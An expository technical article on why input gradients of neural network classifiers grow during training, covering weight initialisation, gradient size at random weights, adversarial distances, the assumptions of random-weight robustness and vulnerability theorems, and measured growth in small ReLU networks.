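# Why input gradients grow during neural network training, and what this means for robustness bounds

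## What is an input gradient, and how large is it before training?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one logit with respect to the input coordinates. For an image, it gives the rate at which the logit changes as each pixel changes, and it points in the direction in which a small edit raises the logit fastest. Researchers study input gradients largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network predicts a different class.

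Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, which makes the gradient easy to calculate. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for most common architectures, the gradient of a logit then has a length of about one, whatever the number of inputs. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small network to sort signals of 40 numbers into ten classes. The largest gradient they found among the training examples rose from 0.369 before training to about 24.2 afterwards, a factor of roughly 66. Several theorems about robustness to adversarial examples assume random weights. A conclusion that relies on a gradient length of about one may not hold for a network whose gradient is tens of times larger, depending on what else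 training changed.

### Gradients at a point and over a whole domain

Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ at an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates. If the correct class is $c$, the margin is

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x),$$

which is positive when the network is right and zero on the boundary between two classes. Theoretical work often uses a simpler network with a single output whose sign is the label, as De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, do. The margin is then the output times the correct label, +1 or −1.

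The Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so it measures how fast the logit vector can change per unit of change in the input. This norm is at least as large as the length of any single logit's gradient. The figures 0.369 and 24.2 are spectral norms of Jacobians, not lengths of single-logit gradients, although the two are usually similar in size when there are few classes.

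While a gradient describes the network at one input, the Lipschitz constant describes it over a whole domain. It is the largest value of $|f(x)-f(y)| / \|x-y\|_2$ over all pairs of distinct points in the domain. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length in the domain. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restates this standard lemma. The gradient length at any sampled input is therefore a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

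The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants, so multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the network. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. This product is easy to compute, while computing the network's exact constant is NP-hard. But the product can far exceed the exact constant. For a toy classifier with two inputs, Khromov and Singh found a largest gradient of 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the domain, while the product was 389.1. For ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, the product was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A claim that "the Lipschitz constant grew" should therefore specify which of these quantities was measured.

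The loss gradient is a different object again, and confusing it with the input gradient can reverse a conclusion. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log q_c$, where $q_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ after converting its logits to probabilities. Differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla L = \sum_{k \neq c} q_k \,(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_c).$$

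The loss gradient is a sum of differences between logit gradients, each weighted by the probability the network assigns to a wrong class. These weights add up to $1 - q_c$, the prediction error. An untrained network with ten classes puts about 0.9 of its probability on wrong classes. If training reduces this to 0.001 on some example, the sum of the weights shrinks 900-fold. Even if the logit gradients grew 40-fold during training, the loss gradient on that example would still be about 20 times smaller than at the start. Small loss gradients on well-fitted training data are therefore not evidence that the network responds weakly to its input.

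### Why the weights start at the size they do

Engineers chose the scale of the initial weights to keep signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through a network, and this choice also determines the size of the gradient before training. A unit with $n$ inputs computes a weighted sum of them. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of that sum is $n \cdot \mathrm{Var}(w) \cdot E[x^2]$, where $E[x^2]$ is the mean square of an input. If $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ were fixed, units with more inputs would produce larger outputs. Setting $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1/n$ cancels the factor of $n$, so the output is about as large as a typical input.

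Modern networks add a nonlinear step after each layer, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sums it receives are symmetric around zero, so it halves their mean square. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compensates by giving the weights a variance of $2/n$, which is called He initialisation. The first layer needs only $1/d$, because no ReLU acts on the raw input, but the paper uses the factor of 2 there too for simplicity, since an extra factor of 2 in one layer does little harm.

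If each layer rescales the signal by $\beta$, then $L$ layers rescale it by $\beta^L$, which grows exponentially with depth when $\beta > 1$ and shrinks exponentially when $\beta < 1$. Kaiming He and colleagues consider a network with ten convolutional layers whose initial weights all have a standard deviation of 0.01. The derivatives backpropagated to its second layer are about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule for setting initial weights, which may explain why such networks had failed to learn.

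The same reasoning applies to derivatives travelling backwards through the network, with a layer's number of outputs replacing its number of inputs. The derivation by He and colleagues assumes that certain quantities are independent. *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* (Nguyen, 2021) removes the heuristic steps and confirms that the backward derivatives keep a constant variance exactly when the weights have variance 2 divided by the number of outputs. The forward and backward rules agree when neighbouring layers have equal width, and either is good enough in ordinary designs.

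We can't shrink the input gradient of a deep network simply by choosing smaller initial weights, because the signal that training depends on would vanish.

### The gradient of an untrained network

The simplest case is a single linear neuron $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with $d$ inputs and weights of variance $1/d$. Its input gradient is the weight vector $w$. Each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the expected squared length of the vector is $d \times 1/d = 1$. Adding inputs makes each coordinate smaller but doesn't change the expected squared length.

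Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain why the answer is nearly the same for a deep ReLU network. By the chain rule, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all paths through the network from that input to that logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active. Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms between different paths, because the weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Each path then contributes a factor of $2/n$ from the weights and ½ from the ReLU at each layer, or $1/n$ per layer. The number of paths is the product of the hidden layer widths, which cancels all these factors except the $1/d$ of the input layer. At any depth, the mean square of each coordinate is therefore $1/d$, and the mean squared length of the gradient is 1.

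That proof assumes that the ReLUs switch on and off independently of the weights, which is only approximately true. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, obtained the same $1/d$ for fully connected networks without this assumption, using only the symmetry of the weights around zero. Hanin also showed that the fourth moment of a derivative grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths, so gradients can vary more between random networks when this sum is larger. With ten hidden layers of 256 units, the sum is 0.04 and the gradient is fairly predictable. With ten layers of 10 units, the sum is 1 and the gradient can vary considerably from one draw of the weights to the next.

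The gradient's typical length is of order one, but its exact value depends on convention and design. Both proofs place a ReLU after the output. Most classifiers have none there, which doubles the mean square and makes the typical length about $\sqrt{2}$. A first-layer weight variance of $1/d$ brings it back to 1. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values by their mean, has a larger effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that layers averaging over $a_1, \dots, a_n$ values divide the gradient's length by $\sqrt{a_1 \cdots a_n}$, so three layers of 2×2 pooling cut it by a factor of 8. Their theorems do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

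For random weights, the largest gradient norm over all inputs, called the Lipschitz constant, is mostly not much larger than the gradient norm at one fixed input, the case discussed so far. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, proved a result that, converted to the usual He scaling, makes the Lipschitz constant of a random ReLU network with one hidden layer also of order one. For deeper networks, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows exponentially with depth but very slowly with width. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the gradient at a single point has the same order as the upper bound over all points, at least when input changes are measured in an $\ell^p$ norm with $p \geq 2$. The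 proofs use the randomness of the weights throughout, so they give no reason to expect the same after training.

### From a gradient to a distance

The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It depends on the norm used to measure size. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

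Near an input $x$, a small change $\delta$ alters the margin by about $\nabla m(x) \cdot \delta$. An attacker with a limited budget $\varepsilon$ wants this product to be as negative as possible. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best move is to shift every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that hurts, and the margin then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates. That sum is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. Mathematicians call $\ell_1$ the dual norm of $\ell_\infty$, and in general the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. Setting the fall in the margin equal to the margin itself gives the first-order estimate of adversarial distance:

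$$\text{distance in } \ell_p \;\approx\; \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}.$$

With several classes, the margin's gradient is the difference between two logit gradients. Before training, these two gradients are uncorrelated, so their difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3072$ input values. If each value has a size of about 1, the Euclidean norm of the input is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. The single linear neuron takes this image as input, with weights drawn from a normal distribution of variance $1/3072$, and the sign of its output is the label. Over random draws of the weights, the output has a standard deviation of 1 and falls within 0.67 of zero half the time, so 0.67 is a typical margin. The gradient has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, or 44.

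| How the change is measured | The attacker's best move | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Move straight along the gradient | about 1 | about 0.67 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Shift every value by the same amount, with chosen signs | about 44 | about 0.015 |
| $\ell_1$ | Change only the value with the largest weight | about 0.07 | about 10 |

Changing each pixel value by 1.5% is enough to flip the label. If changes of the same size have random signs, their 3072 small effects mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by 0.015, about 44 times less than under the attack. The attack moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.67, or 1.2% of the input's norm of 55.

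Larger images make the percentage smaller. With 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the input norm rises to about 388 while the $\ell_2$ distance stays at 0.67, or 0.17% of the norm. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability to changes of a fixed size per pixel would grow in proportion to $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to $\sqrt{d}$, because the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. De Palma and colleagues proved a guarantee with the same scaling for very wide random networks of many layers. Recent experiments on real image data agree with this scaling, but only qualitatively. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the average mean squared error of a successful untargeted attack fell about 15-fold on one dataset as the image resolution rose from 64 to 400, and between five- and sixfold on another.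 Mean squared error divides by the number of pixels, so it would fall even if the Euclidean distance to the boundary stayed constant.

The distance formula is exact for the linear neuron but approximate for a ReLU network, because the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) justifies the approximation before training by showing that, with high probability, a random deep network is close to linear in a relatively large ball around a given input. There is no such theorem for trained networks, but a weaker statement holds for any network. The distance is at least the margin divided by the margin's Lipschitz constant, because that constant limits how fast the margin can fall.

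The distance in the formula depends on the output as well as the gradient, so the gradient's growth factor alone does not determine how far away the boundary is. If training multiplied the neuron's gradient by 66 and left its output at 0.67, the boundary would be only 0.01 away in $\ell_2$. But if someone multiplied all the weights by 66, the output and the gradient would both grow by that factor, leaving every prediction and adversarial distance unchanged.

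## What do robustness theorems for random weights prove, and what do they assume?

A robustness guarantee is a lower bound on the adversarial distance, which is the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, and a vulnerability theorem is an upper bound on it. If the input gradient grows and the margin does not, the decision boundary moves closer to the input. That can make a guarantee false, but the conclusion of a vulnerability theorem stays true as long as the network remains nearly linear over that distance.

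For random weights, both kinds of theorem give about the same distance from an input to the decision boundary. When each of the input's $d$ coordinates has a size of about 1, its Euclidean norm is about $\sqrt{d}$, and the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is of order one, or a fraction $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the norm, up to logarithmic factors. De Palma and colleagues present the lower bound on this distance as a guarantee, while most other authors use the upper bound to explain why adversarial examples are so common.

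All these theorems fix the input before drawing the weights, and their conclusions hold with high probability over the draw. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a random network therefore has nearby adversarial examples for most inputs from any given distribution. The theorems assume that the weights are independent of the input, which is no longer true of the training examples once training has fitted the weights to them.

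### A guarantee from Gaussian processes

De Palma and colleagues consider networks with a single output $f(x)$, which can have convolutional or fully connected layers, pooling and skip connections. All weights and biases are independent normal variables with mean zero, and the number of channels in every hidden layer goes to infinity. In this limit the output is a Gaussian process, meaning its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The mean is zero, so the covariance $K(x,y) = E[f(x)f(y)]$ determines the distribution.

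The proof needs two properties of this covariance. For some constants $C$ and $M$, and all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\sqrt{K(x,x)} \;\geq\; C\,\|x\|_2, \qquad \sqrt{E\big[(f(x)-f(y))^2\big]} \;\leq\; M C\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

The left inequality means that outputs are typically not too small, and the right one means that they typically change slowly between inputs. De Palma and colleagues prove both for their networks. $M$ is the square root of the ratio of the number of pixels in the input to the number in the last layer before the network flattens its channels into a vector. For a fully connected network, $M = 1$.

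The argument then has four steps.

1. Suppose that the output at the input $x_0$ is $a > 0$. Given this value, the output at a nearby point $x$ is a mean, $a\,K(x,x_0)/K(x_0,x_0)$, minus a random fluctuation that is zero at $x_0$. Close to $x_0$, the mean is close to $a$.
2. The label can change within a region around $x_0$ only if the fluctuation somewhere reaches the mean. The question is therefore how large the largest fluctuation in the region can be.
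3. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected largest fluctuation by the number of small balls needed to cover the region. For an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $r$, which takes relatively few Euclidean balls to cover, the bound is $MCr$ times a factor of order $(\ln d)^{3/2}$. The Borell–TIS inequality adds that the largest fluctuation rarely exceeds its expectation by much more than $MCr$.
4. The output at $x_0$ is a normal variable with a standard deviation of at least $C\|x_0\|_2$. The probability that it is small enough for the fluctuation to cancel it is at most of order $Mr(\ln d)^{3/2}/\|x_0\|_2$.

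If we accept a failure probability of $\delta$, the last step gives a safe radius in the $\ell_1$ norm:

$$r = \frac{\delta\sqrt{\pi}\,\|x_0\|_2}{M\left(12\sqrt{\ln 4d} + 8 \ln d\,\sqrt{\ln 2d} + 2\sqrt{\pi}\right)} .$$

Since $\|x_0\|_2$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, the $\ell_1$ distance to the boundary is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius $s$ fits inside an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $s\sqrt{d}$, so the $\ell_2$ distance is at least of order one. By the same reasoning, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is at least of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

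The formula predicts how distances scale much better than it predicts the distances themselves. The single linear neuron with 3072 inputs satisfies both inequalities with $M = 1$. For $\delta = 0.5$, the formula gives a safe $\ell_1$ radius of about 0.21, while the neuron's typical $\ell_1$ distance is about 10. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not sharp. The radius is also proportional to the failure probability $\delta$, because a random network sometimes has an output very close to zero. Lowering $\delta$ from 50% to 1% therefore makes the safe radius 50 times smaller.

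The same theorem gives a far larger safe distance along any single direction chosen before the weights are drawn. With $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, we can move the input by 30% of its norm without crossing a boundary. For the image with 3072 pixel values, that is a Euclidean distance of about 17, compared with 0.67 for an attack along the neuron's gradient.

None of these bounds contains the variances of the weights and biases, as De Palma and colleagues remark. $C$ appears in both inequalities and cancels in step 4, since larger random weights increase both the output and its rate of change. The guarantee therefore requires independent normal weights, which fix the ratio between the output's size and its rate of change, but not a gradient of length one.

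The guarantee still holds after one idealised form of training. Suppose a random network of the same architecture generated the true labels, and training uses Bayesian inference to pick a classifier at random from the networks that agree with the training labels. Averaged over the possible labels, this classifier has the same distribution as an untrained network, so its adversarial distances also have the same distribution as an untrained network's. De Palma and colleagues conjecture that a similar guarantee holds after gradient descent, under additional assumptions about the training data.

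### Vulnerability measured by the gradient

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate the size of the gradient instead of locating the boundary. Their networks have one logit per class and satisfy five hypotheses:

- **H1.** A ReLU follows every unit outside the input layer and sets half of its inputs to zero, independently of the weights.
- **H2.** The units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer more than once.
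- **H3.** Every weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, as in He initialisation.
- **H4.** Weights in different layers are independent.
- **H5.** Any two weights of the same unit are uncorrelated.

These hypotheses involve only means, variances and correlations, apart from the independence in H1 and H4. The weights need not be normal, and the layers can have any width. Under H1 to H5, the typical length of a logit's gradient does not depend on the number of inputs $d$, by the earlier path-counting argument. If the paths from each input to the output also pass through the same collection of layer sizes, every coordinate of the gradient is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Fully connected networks meet this symmetry condition exactly, and convolutional networks meet it except near the edges of the image.

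The growth of vulnerability with $\sqrt{d}$ follows from these sizes. An attack that changes each coordinate by about $\varepsilon$ has an $\ell_p$ norm of about $\varepsilon\, d^{1/p}$. To first order, the best attack of that norm raises the loss by the norm times the dual norm of the loss gradient, $\|\nabla L\|_q$. With coordinates of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, this dual norm scales as $d^{1/q - 1/2}$. The increase in the loss therefore scales as

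$$\varepsilon\, d^{1/p} \cdot d^{1/q - 1/2} = \varepsilon \sqrt{d},$$

whichever norm the attacker uses.

"Vulnerability" here means a first-order increase in the loss, which is a weaker condition than the existence of an adversarial example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every classification unchanged but alters the cross-entropy, and so the measured increase in loss. Their result therefore depends on the variance in H3, unlike the guarantee of De Palma and colleagues, which does not depend on any variance.

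Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that their assumptions about the weights "do not hold after training". For trained networks, they offer the theorems' results as order-of-magnitude estimates to be checked by experiment.

### Proofs that construct an adversarial example

Another group of theorems establishes that a short move along the gradient changes the label. Most of them rest on the same argument, which Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, state in a compact form. Scale the input so that its norm is about $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, there are constants $a$ and $C$, not depending on $d$, such that

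- the output is small: $|f(x)| \leq a$;
- the gradient is not small: $\|\nabla f(x)\| \geq C$;
- the gradient is stable: $\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \leq C/3$ for every $x'$ within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$.

If $f(x)$ is positive, moving in a straight line against the gradient at $x$ lowers the output at a rate of at least $C - C/3 = 2C/3$ throughout. After a distance of $2a/C$, the output has fallen by at least $4a/3$. It started at no more than $a$, so it is now negative. This distance is a constant, while the norm of the input is about $\sqrt{d}$.

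The small output is easiest to explain for ReLU networks without biases, where $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* uses the fact that the gradient of a random network points in a uniformly random direction, so in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $x$. With 3072 inputs and a gradient of length 1, the output could be as large as 55 if the gradient pointed along $x$, but its typical size is only 0.67. Training could change this by turning the gradient towards $x$, which would raise the margin without making the gradient longer.

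The stability of the gradient takes more work. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the network

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, \psi(w_i \cdot x),$$

with $k$ hidden units, an activation function $\psi$, random normal vectors $w_i$ of length about 1 and random signs $a_i$. Assume first that $\psi$ is smooth. The second derivative of $f$ along a unit vector $u$ contains the squares $(w_i \cdot u)^2$, each of which is about $1/d$. Along any one direction, the second derivative is therefore about $1/d$, and its largest value over all directions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance $R$ changes the gradient by at most about $R/\sqrt{d}$. This is negligible as long as $R$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, and the attack needs only an $R$ of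 order one.

A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so for ReLU networks Bubeck and colleagues bound the difference between the two gradients directly, with a separate argument for very short distances.

### Which networks the construction covers

The theorems in this group differ mainly in the widths, depths and activation functions they allow. Daniely and Schacham studied ReLU networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof needs the gradient's norm to stay large enough near $x$, but does not need the gradient to be stable. It uses surjectivity. A matrix is $c$-surjective if the image of the unit ball contains a ball of radius $c$. A random matrix with far fewer rows than columns has this property for some constant $c$, and keeps it even after most of its columns are deleted.

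Inactive ReLUs in effect delete columns from the weight matrices whose product is the gradient. Within a distance of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ from $x$, only about $\ln d$ of the clearly active units in any layer can switch off. This leaves enough columns to keep the gradient's length above a constant throughout the region. The output at $x$ is at most about $\sqrt{\ln d}$, so gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) therefore changes the output's sign within a distance of that order.

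Bubeck and colleagues covered networks with a single hidden layer wider than the input. Their ReLU theorem allows widths from about $d \ln^2 d$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For smooth activations, the width only has to exceed a constant and grow more slowly than exponentially in $d$. They also replaced gradient flow with a single gradient step, which matches the fast one-step attacks that work in practice. For ReLU networks, they note that a step along $\sum_i a_i w_i$ would work as well as a step along the gradient. This direction does not depend on $x$, so it works for different inputs.

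*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* extends the result to any constant number of layers, whose widths can rise and fall. The proof controls the gradient everywhere in a ball around $x$ by using a fine grid of points. The number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of the space the grid fills. A narrow layer reduces this dimension for all later layers, so the proof starts a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than all those before it.

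The width condition in this proof is extremely demanding. With $\ell$ hidden layers, the narrowest layer, counting the input, must have at least

$$(A\,\ell \ln d_{\max})^{240\,\ell}\, \ln(1/\delta)$$

units, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width, $\delta$ is the failure probability and $A$ is an unspecified constant. For an image with 3072 input values and one hidden layer, the bracket is at least 8 even if $A = 1$, and its 240th power exceeds $10^{216}$. No network that reads such images can meet the condition. The theorem describes what happens as all the dimensions grow, and whether networks of ordinary size behave in the same way is a matter for experiment. On this point the random-weight theory does well: De Palma and colleagues attacked untrained residual networks and found that distances followed the predicted scaling from about 100 input dimensions upwards.

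The assumption of constant depth matters because very deep random ReLU networks can have no adversarial examples at all. The same paper considers networks with at least $d^3$ hidden layers of equal and suitably large width. With probability at least 0.9, the outputs for any two inputs of equal norm differ by a relative amount of order $\sqrt{\ln d / d}$, so the network gives every input the same label and is useless as a classifier. This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. For perpendicular inputs to a wide network, the cosine of the angle rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and it tends to 1 with depth.

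Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limits on width found in earlier theorems. Their theorem holds for networks of constant depth whose layer widths tend to infinity at any rate, and for almost any continuous, non-constant activation function whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial. It shows that extremely wide random networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, are not more robust than narrower ones. The earlier theorems had left that question open.

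For very wide, fully connected ReLU networks, this result and the guarantee of De Palma and colleagues together give upper and lower bounds on the $\ell_2$ distance from an input to the decision boundary. For an input of norm $\sqrt{d}$, this distance is typically at least a constant divided by a power of $\ln d$ and smaller than any function that tends to infinity with $d$, however slowly.

The gradient and the function depend on the same weights, so the attack direction is not independent of the function. To handle this, Montanari and Wu split the first weight matrix $W$ into the part that acts on $x$ and the part that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$. For independent normal weights of equal variance, these two parts are independent. The derivatives of the first layer's activation functions depend only on $Wx$, so knowing them does not change the distribution of the perpendicular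 part. Repeating this layer by layer gives the joint distribution of the output before and after the attack. The function then needs to be nearly linear only along the line of the attack, not throughout a ball.

With ReLUs, rescaling the weights leaves distances unchanged, but scale matters again with more general activation functions. Montanari and Wu give the counterexample $\sigma(t) = \max(t - 1, 0)$. If the input is much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, nearly all the hidden units receive values far below 1, where this function is flat, so a small perturbation changes nothing.

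### Random convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image. Written as a matrix, the layer is very large but contains few independent random numbers, so the standard estimates for random matrices do not work. Two recent papers work around this problem in different ways.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality instead of the gradient. The input has $n$ positions with $d$ channels each, so $d$ here is the number of channels, not the total number of input coordinates. The proof considers all the inputs produced by applying the same rotation of the $d$-dimensional channel space at every position. The isoperimetric inequality, which relates the size of a set to the size of its neighbourhood, shows that if a set contains a substantial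 fraction of these rotated inputs, then almost all of them lie close to it. If the output is positive on a substantial fraction of them and negative on another, almost every rotated input is close to both sets, and so to a change of label. Since rotation doesn't change the distribution of the first layer's weights, the original input is as likely to be close to a change of label as a randomly rotated one.

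The proof must also show that both signs occur often enough. If every activation function is odd, meaning that $\sigma(-t) = -\sigma(t)$, then $f(-x) = -f(x)$, so the two signs are equally common. In this case, only the first layer has to be random. The other layers can have any weights, width and depth, as long as they are independent of the first. For ReLU networks, Daniely assumes constant depth, independent normal weights in every layer, and a number of channels that grows faster than $\ln(nd)$.

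The theorem for odd activations allows an arbitrarily long input gradient, since the later layers can multiply it by any factor. But ordinary training violates its independence assumption. Even with the first layer frozen at its random weights, gradient descent would fit the later layers to the features that the first layer computes.

For odd activations and an even $d$, an adversarial example lies within a distance of

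$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\, \|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, unless the output at $x$ is exactly zero. Here $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm of the input written as a $d \times n$ matrix. A fully connected network is the case $n = 1$, where the spectral norm is just the Euclidean norm. With 3072 inputs and a probability of 95%, the bound is about 20% of the input's norm. For a convolutional layer that reads ordinary colour images, the number of channels is only three, and a bound of this type is too weak to be of use. The proof also provides no method for finding the adversarial example.

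Daniely and Mehalel use the gradient again, and obtain both a method for changing the label and a shorter distance. In their networks, one gradient step of constant length changes the label with probability at least 0.95. When most input coordinates are not close to zero, this length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of input coordinates (positions times channels). This is essentially the shortest possible distance, because changing the label of even a random linear function requires a step of this order.

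The proof handles repeated weights with a Fourier decomposition. A convolution acts separately on each spatial frequency, so its large matrix splits into one small block per frequency, with dimension at most twice the number of channels. Standard random-matrix estimates apply to each block, and together they bound the whole layer's singular values. Because these are bounded, the gradient stays stable near the input.

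This result requires more assumptions. The depth must be constant. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, and it cannot grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must have two continuous derivatives, which excludes the ReLU but includes its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

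### The assumptions compared

All of these theorems require at least one layer of random weights that is independent of the other layers. Training tends to violate this assumption, because gradient descent updates each layer according to the current weights of all the others. The size of the weights seldom puts a trained network outside the theorems. In a ReLU network, rescaling a layer changes the output and the gradient by the same factor, so the results about distance hold at any common scale of the weights in each layer. In the table, "fan-in" is the number of inputs to a unit.

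| Theorem | Direction | Weight law and independence | Variance | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | Guarantee | Normal, all independent | Any, can differ between layers | Infinite | Any fixed depth |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Vulnerability, as first-order increase in loss | Any law with mean zero; layers independent, weights of a unit uncorrelated, ReLUs independent of weights | 2/fan-in | Any | Any |
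| Daniely and Schacham | Vulnerability | Normal, all independent | Any | Each layer much narrower than the last | Constant |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Vulnerability | Normal first layer, random signs in the second, all independent | 1/fan-in; scale irrelevant for ReLU | Below exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also above about $d \ln^2 d$ | One hidden layer |
| *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* | Vulnerability | Normal, all independent | Any | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | Constant |
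| Montanari and Wu | Vulnerability | Normal, all independent | 1/fan-in; scale irrelevant for ReLU | Tends to infinity at any rate | Constant |
| Daniely, odd activations | Vulnerability, existence only | First layer unchanged in law by rotation and independent of the rest; other layers arbitrary | Any | Any | Any |
| Daniely, ReLU | Vulnerability, existence only | Normal, layers independent | 1/fan-in; scale irrelevant | Channels grow faster than $\ln(nd)$ | Constant |
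| Daniely and Mehalel | Vulnerability | Normal, all independent apart from weight sharing | 1/fan-in | Channels at least logarithmic in positions, with limited growth between layers | Constant |

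## How much do input gradients grow during training, and in which networks?

In small ReLU networks, training has multiplied the largest input gradient by about 40 to 60. Khromov and Singh reported these figures in 2023 and published a revised version at ICLR in 2024. They also plotted growth in two ImageNet classifiers but gave no factor. There seems to be no published figure for language models.

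A growth factor is the ratio of the input gradient's size after training to its size before training. Initial sizes differ so much between architectures that the same trained network could have a growth factor of 10 or 1,000, depending on how its designers set the initial weights.

### Growth in small ReLU networks

Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. They minimised the cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without regularisation. They compared two quantities with their values before training: the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training example, and the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

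| Hidden units | Growth of the largest Jacobian norm | Growth of the product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

These figures are averages over four runs. The 66-fold rise quoted earlier, from 0.369 to 24.2, comes from a single run at width 256.

In the wider network, the largest gradient grew four times as much as the product that bounds it, so it must have started at no more than a quarter of the bound. Scaling up the weight matrices would have raised both by the same factor, so larger weights cannot fully explain this growth.

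Khromov and Singh also give values over time for one run at width 256. The table lists the largest Jacobian norm and the steepest slope between any two training examples, $\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2/\|x-y\|_2$, with multiples of the starting values in brackets.

| Epoch | Largest Jacobian norm | Steepest slope between two examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 1.336 (3.6) | 0.865 (5.2) |
| 2,000 | 3.762 (10) | 2.752 (17) |
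| 5,000 | 7.974 (22) | 5.591 (34) |
| 10,000 | 9.928 (27) | 6.361 (39) |
| 50,000 | 19.390 (53) | 8.840 (54) |

By epoch 50,000, the slope between examples had grown about as much as the gradient at a point. The function was therefore changing much faster over the distances that separate real inputs, not just in tiny kinks around individual examples. Late in training, however, the growth was more local. Between epochs 5,000 and 50,000, the largest gradient rose 2.4-fold, while the steepest slope between examples rose only 1.6-fold.

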